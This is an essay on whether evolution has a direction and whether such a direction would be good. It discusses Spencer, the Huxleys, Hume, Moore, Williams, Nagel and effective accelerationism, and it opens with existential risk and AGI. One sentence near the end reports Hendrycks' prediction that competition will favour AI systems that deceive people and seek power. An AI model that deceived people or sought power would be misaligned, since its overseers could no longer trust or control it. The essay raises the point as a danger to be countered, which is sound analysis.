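Suppose the chance of humanity destroying itself has been 1 in 200 every year since 1945. The chance of surviving the 81 years to 2026 would be 0.995^81, or about 67 per cent, so we would expect to have survived even if the danger were that high. Yet at the same rate we would have an even chance of lasting another 138 years, and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting another thousand. The record is also biased, because nobody would be here to study it if we had destroyed ourselves.

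The same shortage of evidence weakens Klotz's pessimistic argument. He points out that people took about 290,000 years to invent farming and only 10,000 more to build nuclear weapons, and infers from this one case that any generally intelligent species would soon become able to destroy itself. He adds that astronomers have detected no other civilisations, which might mean that civilisations tend to destroy themselves. But it might instead mean that generally intelligent species hardly ever evolve, as the hard-steps model predicts, and Klotz accepts that this part of his argument is speculative.

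#### Asteroids

Klotz says the most compelling objection to his view is that only an intelligent species could deliberately prevent a mass extinction. A horseshoe crab, for example, will never foresee an asteroid impact. He replies that no species has yet shown that it can prevent a mass extinction.

People have begun to test ways of deflecting asteroids. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that circles a larger one. The impact shortened the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by about half an hour. The asteroid that ended the Cretaceous was roughly 10 kilometres across, which would make it about 240,000 times as massive as Dimorphos if the two were equally dense. Nobody has shown that we could deflect something that large. But astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids of that size, and decades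 of warning would greatly reduce the push needed to make one miss Earth.

Such impacts are also extremely rare. If one comes every 100 million years or so, preventing it removes a risk of about 1 in 100 million a year. A technology that added even a 1 in a million annual risk of self-destruction would add a hundred times as much risk as it removed. Intelligence could still help a species last if the self-made danger is temporary. At a risk of 1 in 200 a year, humanity would have a 61 per cent chance of surviving another century. If people then brought the risk close to zero, their descendants could go on deflecting asteroids for far longer than any crab species could expect to avoid them by luck. Whether general intelligence helps a species last therefore depends mostly on whether that species learns to control the dangers it creates, and there is no earlier case in biology from which to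 estimate the odds.

#### From animals to machines

Klotz wrote the paper mainly to question the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad problem-solving ability. Most discussion of AGI's dangers concerns alignment, which means making such a system pursue aims that people would accept. Klotz thinks even a well-aligned system could be dangerous, because an agent that can change the world in powerful ways will cause effects it cannot foresee. He concludes that those who want to build AGI should have to show that the risks are manageable. He adds that if such machines were conscious, their makers would owe them the chance of a good life, and that giving them general intelligence might make a good life less likely.

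The biological evidence is of little use for judging software. Large brains put mammals at risk through long pregnancies and late weaning, which software doesn't have. Burrows, body size and geographic range have no clear equivalent in software either. Klotz himself calls the analogy imperfect, though he thinks the burden of proof lies with the builders.

The point that powerful abilities can cause unintended harm still applies. It is a serious reason for caution, but it doesn't depend on horseshoe crabs having outlived the dinosaurs.

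## If evolution had a direction, would that make the direction good?

Suppose palaeontologists found that most animal lineages had become more intelligent over the past 500 million years. Critics of the idea that evolution leads upward would have to give up their claim that selection has no general bias toward intelligence. They could still say that evolution moving in a direction does not make that direction good.

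Some writers start with facts about evolution and at some point begin to call the later or more successful forms "higher" or "better". Hardly any say outright that whatever evolves is good, so to judge such an argument we need to find where the value judgment first appears and what supports it.

### Spencer's "more evolved" conduct

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer, in *The Data of Ethics* (1879), wanted to put morality on a scientific basis because he thought moral rules were losing their religious authority. He defined conduct as acts adjusted to ends. This definition includes much of what animals do but excludes purposeless movements, such as those of an epileptic fit.

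In Spencer's account, conduct evolves as these adjustments improve. The simplest creatures move about with hardly any aim. More evolved animals are better at staying alive and raising young, though often at the expense of other animals. Conduct can reach its highest stage only in permanently peaceful societies, where people help one another and pursue their own ends without hindering anyone else.

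Spencer then asked what "good" means. We call a knife good when it cuts, and he thought we likewise call conduct good when it supports life, whether our own, our children's or other people's. He thought conduct gets better at all three as it evolves, so he concluded that what we call good is "the relatively more evolved conduct".

But a knife is good only for a purpose that someone already has. A murderer's knife may be a very good knife, but that does not excuse the murder. Spencer knew that he therefore needed a reason to think that supporting life is worth doing. He wrote that if life were mostly misery, we should blame conduct that prolongs it, and evolution might have been a mistake.

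Spencer answered that optimists and pessimists both judge life by whether it brings more pleasure than pain. On this view, conduct is good or bad depending on the total pleasure and pain it causes. This moral standard is not an evolutionary one, because it would condemn more evolved conduct if that conduct made everyone miserable.

### Julian Huxley's plan for UNESCO

The biologist Julian Huxley claimed in *UNESCO Its Purpose and Its Philosophy* (1946) that evolution gives human values "external standards" and lets us tell desirable trends from undesirable ones. He was about to become the first head of UNESCO, the United Nations' new agency for education, science and culture, and he wanted it to have an evolutionary philosophy.

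Huxley did not think every trend was desirable. He believed that most, such as the one that produced the horse, only fit a lineage more closely to one way of life and reach a dead end. A few, such as the evolution of mammals from reptiles, improve an animal's overall organisation and allow further improvement. Huxley called only these trends progressive. In his view, they lead to greater complexity, more control over the environment, greater mental powers and, in humans alone, a better understanding of what is valuable in itself. He wrote that humanity's destiny is "to realise the maximum progress in the minimum time".

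The fossil evidence for such broad trends is much weaker than Huxley supposed, but his argument would have a problem even if the evidence were strong. Leaving the way open for further change does not make a trend desirable. Bacteria that keep evolving resistance to new antibiotics also leave it open, and that harms patients. The last item on Huxley's list, the understanding of what is valuable, does give a reason to call a trend desirable, but to use it he must already know what is valuable. He would then be evaluating what evolution produces by a standard that comes from human judgement.

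That judgement can matter a great deal. In the same pamphlet, Huxley said that "deliberate eugenic measures" could improve people's inborn mental powers. Whether anyone should attempt this is a moral question, which we cannot answer by listing evolutionary trends.

### Hume's missing premise

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained about writers on morality who describe what *is* the case and then, without explanation, start telling the reader what *ought* to be. An evolutionary argument can make the same jump:

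1. A taste for revenge helped our ancestors leave more offspring.
2. Therefore, we ought to take revenge.

The conclusion that evolution's direction is good would follow if we added the premise that people ought to do whatever helped their ancestors leave more offspring. But no fossil or experiment could support that premise, and few people would accept it if it were stated explicitly.

Hume's point shows that someone who thinks evolution's direction is good needs a moral premise and has to defend it on moral grounds. It does not prove that the direction is bad or worthless. Facts can still matter to ethics. If we ought to avoid causing needless pain, then evidence that lobsters feel pain gives us a reason to treat them differently.

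*Evolution to Autonomy* reports that philosophers still widely accept the gap between facts and values, and that defenders of evolutionary ethics have not agreed on how to cross it. It also objects that Hume's scepticism rested on Newton's picture of the world, which later physics and biology have shown to be inadequate. That may be true of the history, but the argument about revenge lacks a premise under either Newton's or Einstein's physics.

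### Moore's open question

Someone could try to avoid Hume's objection by defining "good" as "more evolved". They would then need no extra premise to conclude that what is more evolved is good.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore argued against defining goodness as any natural property, such as being more evolved or being pleasant. People who understand all the words can still sensibly ask, "This conduct is more evolved, but is it good?", whereas anyone who knows what "bachelor" means already knows that a bachelor is unmarried. Moore concluded that "good" and "more evolved" do not mean the same thing. He called the mistake of identifying goodness with a natural property the naturalistic fallacy.

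The book's chapter *Naturalistic Ethics* applies this to Spencer. Moore says that Spencer shows at length that some conduct is more evolved, then claims to have shown that it is morally better, without an argument connecting the two. Moore also attributes a different view to Spencer, that pleasure is the only good and evolution is merely a guide to where we will find it. In that case, Spencer still has to show that more evolved conduct is always more pleasant on the whole, which Moore thinks would be extremely difficult.

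Even if life in general contains more pleasure than pain, conduct that produces more life need not be better by Spencer's standard, which is pleasure. As Moore points out, someone who cares only about pleasure should prefer a small amount of intensely pleasant life to a much larger amount that is barely worth living. Suppose we could measure pleasure in units, and one life lasts 40 years with a surplus of five units a year, while another lasts 100 years with a surplus of one unit a year. The shorter life has a total surplus of 200 units, and the longer one only 100.

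A well-known weakness of the open question argument is that it tests what words mean, not what things are. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it turned out to be. Many philosophers therefore think that goodness could be a natural property, perhaps something to do with happiness, even though "good" and "happy" differ in meaning.

This reply gives little support to the claim that goodness is the same as being more evolved. Chemists had evidence that every sample of water was H₂O, but the claim about goodness has counterexamples. A strain of tuberculosis that resists every drug is newer than its parent strain and has outcompeted it in treated patients, yet nobody thinks it is morally better.

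### Two biologists who took ethics to be against nature

Julian Huxley's grandfather, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion half a century earlier, though he too accepted evolution. The New Atlantis' *Evolution and Ethics, Revisited* (2014) quotes Darwin as writing, in the year the *Origin* appeared, "If I can convert Huxley, I shall be content." Huxley was soon convinced and became the best-known defender of Darwin's theory.

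In an Oxford lecture in 1893, Huxley used the phrase "cosmic process" for the workings of nature, including the struggle for existence. He said that a society makes moral progress by combating this process instead of imitating it. In his view, ethics requires people to help one another instead of pushing competitors aside as individuals do in the struggle for existence, and its aim is "the fitting of as many as possible to survive".

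Two of Huxley's arguments directly challenge the inference from "selected" to "better". First, cruelty and greed evolved just as sympathy did, so a thief follows nature as closely as a philanthropist. Second, "fittest" sounds like "best", but which organisms are fittest depends entirely on conditions. He pointed out that if the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants there might be lichens and microscopic algae.

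Huxley based his ethics on a moral premise, not on biology. In *Evolution and Ethics*, he says he knows of no one who doubts that people should use whatever power they have to make things better. Because he states this premise openly, Hume's objection to deriving "ought" from "is" does not apply.

In *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective*, the American biologist George C. Williams (1988) thought Huxley was too mild when he sometimes called nature morally indifferent. Williams preferred "gross immorality", because later research had shown that natural selection maximises short-sighted selfishness.

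Even the kindness that animals show has narrow limits. According to a rule that the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964, selection favours helping a relative if

r × B > C,

where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely the two are related. For a daughter r is 0.5, and for a nephew it is 0.25. So if a female has food to give to one of them, selection favours giving it to the nephew only if he would gain more than twice as much from it. Ground squirrels give alarm calls mainly when close relatives are nearby. Williams adds that animals also help others because they expect something in return or because the others manipulate them, and he admires none of these reasons.

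Much of what animals do is worse. When a male langur, a kind of monkey, takes over a group of females, he may kill the infants that are still nursing, because their mothers then become fertile sooner. He gains only a few months, but selection can favour his behaviour however much the mother loses. In one colony of prairie dogs, infanticide affected nearly half the litters. Williams also compares animals with the people of Houston, which apparently had the highest murder rate of any big American city at the time. To have a good chance of seeing a murder there, an observer would have to watch ten residents without a break for three centuries, which adds up to 3,000 years of human life. Biologists who watch a wild population for 1,000 hours or more usually record a death from fighting. Even if they could see 100 animals at once, 1,000 hours would add up to only about 11 years of animal life.

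Williams reverses Spencer's conclusion, writing that "what is, in the biological world, normally ought not." He avoids Spencer's mistake because he relies on an ordinary moral premise, that suffering and violent death are bad. But his conclusion would be a poor rule for judging new cases. Wounds heal and parents feed their young by nature too, and that is no reason to think healing or feeding is bad.

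Calling nature immoral is also more controversial than saying that terrible things happen in it. Williams contrasts a person struck by lightning with one bitten by a rattlesnake, which, unlike lightning, has weapons that selection shaped for producing victims. He compares selection to war, which pacifists call immoral because of what it regularly does to people, whoever started it. In *Befriending an Amoral Nature*, the theologian John Cobb (1988) replied that moral judgements of nature are not appropriate, though he affirmed the intrinsic value of creation. In *Reply to Comments on "Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective"*, Williams agreed with Cobb that people must work to widen their sympathies but rejected the idea that evolution is in some sense consistently good.

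Cobb is right that a snake does no wrong, since it cannot consider what it is doing. But pain can be bad even when no one is to blame for it, as when an earthquake causes it. So if selection regularly produces infanticide and starvation, the fact that selection produced something is no reason to call it good.

Huxley was puzzled that nature could have produced moral beings who then oppose it. Williams explains this well, arguing that selection is "abysmally stupid" and cannot anticipate later uses of what it builds. Selection shaped our ancestors' hands partly for swinging through trees, and we now use ours to turn doorknobs. Similarly, abilities that evolved for favouring relatives and making deals can lead someone to give blood to a stranger.

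### Can evolved moral rules close the gap?

The historian and philosopher Robert Richards (1986) defends evolutionary ethics by comparing moral rules to rules of logic. People have evolved to follow rules of logic, such as concluding B from "if A then B" and A. Richards argues that they have also evolved to follow moral rules, such as moving from "this act would be good for the community" to "I ought to do it". On his account, someone who sees a child drowning and concludes "I ought to try to save this child" is reasoning correctly by an evolved rule and commits no fallacy.

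The conclusion about the child is certainly right, but this does not show that the rule is right *because* it evolved. Selection may also have left people with a rule that takes them from "this person belongs to a rival group" to "I need not help". If having evolved is enough to justify a rule, this one is justified too, and a bystander is allowed to let a rival's child drown. Otherwise, Richards needs some other reason to prefer the kinder rule.

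The comparison with logic has the same weakness. Many people expect tails after a coin lands heads five times. This habit may well have evolved too, but it is still a mistake. Logical rules are valid because they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and they would be valid even if no animal had evolved to use them.

Richards also likens the moral "ought" to the "ought" in scientific predictions. When lightning strikes nearby, thunder ought to follow. But in a prediction, "ought" only means that something is expected. For example, an engineer who says that a cracked dam ought to burst by morning isn't recommending that it burst.

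Ayala wanted biologists to study direction without judging it. His *What the Biological Sciences Can and Cannot Contribute to Ethics* (2009) separates people's capacity to judge actions right or wrong from the particular norms they accept. Evolution might explain why people make moral judgements at all without establishing which ones they should make. Similarly, the ability to count probably evolved, but how it evolved doesn't determine whether a sum is correct.

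Learning where a moral feeling came from can even make it less trustworthy. Williams quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who thinks a biological explanation often debunks a principle that seemed self-evident. If people feel that relatives matter more than strangers because this feeling spread their ancestors' genes, the feeling alone is weak evidence that relatives do matter more.

Michael Ruse applies this thought to the whole of morality. *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics* (Ruse, 2009) opens with a line that he and the biologist Edward O. Wilson wrote in 1985, which calls ethics "an illusion" that natural selection put in place to make us cooperate. Ruse's project is very different from Spencer's. If Ruse is right and nothing is good independently of what people feel, then evolution's direction isn't either.

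### What a tapeworm's hook is for

Biologists say that the heart is for pumping blood and that eyes are for seeing. A body part can have a purpose in this sense without it being good that the part exists.

Many philosophers explain biological function by the history of selection. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Pumping is its function because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, which is why animals have hearts today. The thumping did not help, so it is not a function, even though doctors find the sound useful. This still explains the heart by its effects, but only by past effects, since the pumping a heart will do tomorrow has no influence on how it came to exist.

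Some tapeworms have a ring of tiny hooks on their heads that hold them to the wall of the host's intestine. The hooks are for holding on in the same sense that the heart is for pumping. Worms whose hooks held well stayed in place and left more eggs, while others were swept out. A hook that is too blunt to grip is defective, but the host is better off if the worm has one.

"Good hook" therefore works like Spencer's "good knife". It means that the hook does what selection favoured it for, which leaves open whether anyone should welcome it. A good hook helps the worm reproduce but harms the person the worm is attached to. A doctor can agree that the hook works well and still give the patient a drug to dislodge the worm.

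Some philosophers define a part's function without reference to its history, as whatever it contributes to the working of the whole. The hook's function is then to keep the worm in place, and the host's interests are still irrelevant. On either account, functions belong to parts of organisms, so hooks and hearts can have functions even if evolution as a whole has none.

### Nagel's universe with a bias toward mind

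In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that physics and natural selection, as most scientists understand them, cannot fully explain consciousness, reasoning or our knowledge of what is good. He suggested that nature might include teleological laws, which would make some changes more likely because they lead toward life and mind. Nagel is an atheist and did not propose a designer.

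Suppose that a chain of 1,000 chemical changes leads to the first living cell, and that at each stage ordinary physics makes the right change and a wrong one equally likely. If a teleological law raised the chance of the right change from 50 to 51 per cent, nobody watching a few of the changes would notice. But the whole chain would become about 400 million times more likely (1.02 to the power of 1,000), though still very unlikely in any one attempt. Nagel recognised that such a law could work only if ordinary physics left more than one future possible. The law would also be quite unlike natural selection, because it could favour a change for what it leads to rather than for any immediate advantage.

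Part of Nagel's argument concerns morality. In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street had pointed out that selection would give people whatever moral beliefs helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not those beliefs were true. It would then be a remarkable coincidence if our beliefs matched moral facts that exist independently of us. Street concluded that there are no such facts. Nagel agreed that the Darwinian account conflicts with independent moral facts, but he was more confident that pain is really bad than that the account is complete, so he concluded that the account is incomplete.

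Many reviewers were unpersuaded. The philosophers Brian Leiter and Michael Weisberg objected that few philosophers or scientists still hold the idea Nagel mainly attacks, that everything reduces to physics. Elliott Sober questioned Nagel's demand that a satisfactory theory should show that minds were likely to appear. Improbable things do happen, such as a shuffled pack of cards ending up in the particular order it does. The geneticist H. Allen Orr replied that if nature has goals, it seems to have many, and consciousness appears to be a low priority.

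Orr's objection fits the evidence from fossils and living animals. Bacteria have thrived for billions of years without brains, and the brains of some lineages have shrunk. A weak bias toward mind could still exist, but Nagel did not say how strong it would be or how anyone could detect it. He is right that nobody has fully explained consciousness, but that is not evidence for any particular explanation.

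Even if Nagel were right, a direction would not be good just because nature had it. A universe with laws biased toward ever more intense pain would also have a direction, and it would be a terrible one. Nagel starts from the conviction that some things are good, then suggests that nature tends to produce beings who can recognise them, which would help explain how we know what is good.

### The "will of the universe"

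Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that looks for a direction in physics. Its supporters want technology, especially artificial intelligence, to advance as quickly as possible. Its founders, writing as Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, set out their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

The *Notes* start from dissipative adaptation, an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. Free energy is energy that can do useful work, such as the energy in sunlight or food. Using it spreads it out as heat and increases a quantity called entropy. The *Notes* claim that the universe strongly favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successively better at this. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help to build larger and smarter civilisations, biological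 or not.

This argument has a step about physics and a step about value. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay by a critic who accepts England's mathematics, examines both but spends most of its length on the physics. England built on an equation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. In simplified form, it is

chance of a change / chance of its exact reversal = e^S,

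where S is the entropy that the change releases into its surroundings, in suitable units. If S is 10, the change is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. For billiard balls that roll to a stop, S is so enormous that nobody will ever see the balls start up again by themselves.

The equation compares a change with its own reversal, so it does not tell us which of two different futures is more likely. England derived a longer equation for that, which has four terms, according to the essay. An outcome is more likely if it uses up more energy on average, which is the term e/acc relies on. But it is also more likely if it is closer to thermal equilibrium, if the route to it is easier to reverse, and if the energy used varies less from one route to another. An outcome favored by one term can still be less likely because of the others.

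Life also doesn't clearly give off more heat than lifeless matter, and heat is the term in England's equation that e/acc emphasises. Sunlight eventually becomes heat whether it falls on a tree or on bare soil. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives and gives off roughly as much solar energy in total, yet nothing lives there. The equation also applies only to systems that receive usable energy from outside, as the Earth does from the Sun, and as far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole receives none.

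If the universe did favour whatever produces the most entropy, it would favour black holes, which contain vastly more entropy than all the stars together. According to the essay's calculations, throwing a supply of bacterial food into any realistic black hole would produce more entropy than letting bacteria grow on the food for any number of generations.

The *Notes* also use Fisher's theorem to argue that regulation slows progress by reducing variety. But the theorem holds even while cheating microbes harm their whole population, and it doesn't show whether companies that outcompete their rivals make people better off.

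Even if the physics is right, it does not follow that the direction is good. The essay points out that if people can choose whether to follow the universe's preference, the preference cannot be very strong, and if they cannot choose, urging them to follow it is useless. Someone thrown out of an aeroplane, for example, does not have to decide whether to obey gravity. Beneath the *Notes*, one reader imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a patient's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil. Even if the doctor is right about what the universe wills, the patient still has good reason to find another doctor.

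Another critique comes from an essay that shares much of the movement's outlook, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The essay accepts that physics helps explain how complex systems grow, but denies that this tells us what ought to happen. Free energy can do useful work, but what counts as useful depends on who is judging. Even if machines rearranged all the atoms in the solar system into one intricate crystal, someone would still have to say what it was for. The essay adds that the laws of thermodynamics do not guarantee that things will go well for people.

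Supporters of e/acc could answer that they value consciousness and want more of it, and the *Notes* do speak of spreading the "light of consciousness" to the stars. That is a respectable moral view, but it doesn't rely on the will of the universe, and it could count against acceleration if the fastest-growing machines turned out not to be conscious. The *Notes* say that unconscious intelligence would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, but they give no evidence.

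In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) also applies selection to machines. He predicts that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI systems that deceive people and seek power. He considers this dangerous and proposes ways to counteract it.

### The same mistake in reverse

Critics of progress can make the same jump from facts to values. They treat survival as the measure of worth when they argue that intelligence is overrated because cockroaches will outlast us, or that cockroaches are better than people because they recover faster from disasters.

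The smallpox virus was extremely successful for centuries. It spread across the inhabited continents and killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century alone. Vaccination campaigns then wiped it out, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. Neither its long success nor its eradication made the virus morally better or worse.

The lack of a drive toward intelligence does not make intelligence worthless either. Selection never favoured the ability to read, for example. If selection for an ability were what made it valuable, reading would have no value and a langur's readiness to kill infants would have some. An ability's rarity does not show that it is worthless. It may be rare because it is useless, but also because it needs a lot of energy or because few lineages had the chance to evolve it.

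The critics conclude that the products of selection do not show us what is of higher value. This is correct, as long as it applies to cockroaches as well as to brains. People can still value intelligence for other reasons.

### What could make intelligence valuable?

One possible reason is what intelligence allows people to do. In *Evolution and Ethics*, Patrick Bateson quotes the hopeful ending of T. H. Huxley's lecture, where Huxley sees no limit to how far "intelligence and will" may "modify the conditions of existence". The end of smallpox is an example. No other animal could have worked out what caused the disease, made a vaccine and organised its delivery to remote villages.

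On this view, the value of intelligence depends on how people use it. Chemists have used the same abilities to make painkillers and nerve gas. Someone who accepts Spencer's test would have to add up the pleasure and pain that intelligence causes, including the pain of animals, and might find that it caused more pain than pleasure in some periods of history.

Intelligence may also be part of a good life, whatever its other effects. Many people would prefer a life in which they understand the world fairly well to an equally pleasant one in which they are mistaken about nearly everything, including whether their friends like them. If they are right, understanding has some value beyond the pleasure it gives. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters will disagree, and measurements of fossil skulls can't settle the disagreement. Sen's proposal to judge progress by the quality of the lives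 that creatures can lead is compatible with either view.

Another reason is that moral thinking takes a certain kind of intelligence. A langur cannot ask whether it should kill an infant, because it cannot consider the infant's point of view. People can consider how things look to someone else, and they sometimes change what they do as a result, though a very clever person may have little interest in using their intelligence that way.

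None of these reasons depends on whether selection favours intelligence, and none implies that clever animals matter more in every respect. A rat cannot understand why its leg hurts, but the pain is no less bad for the rat.
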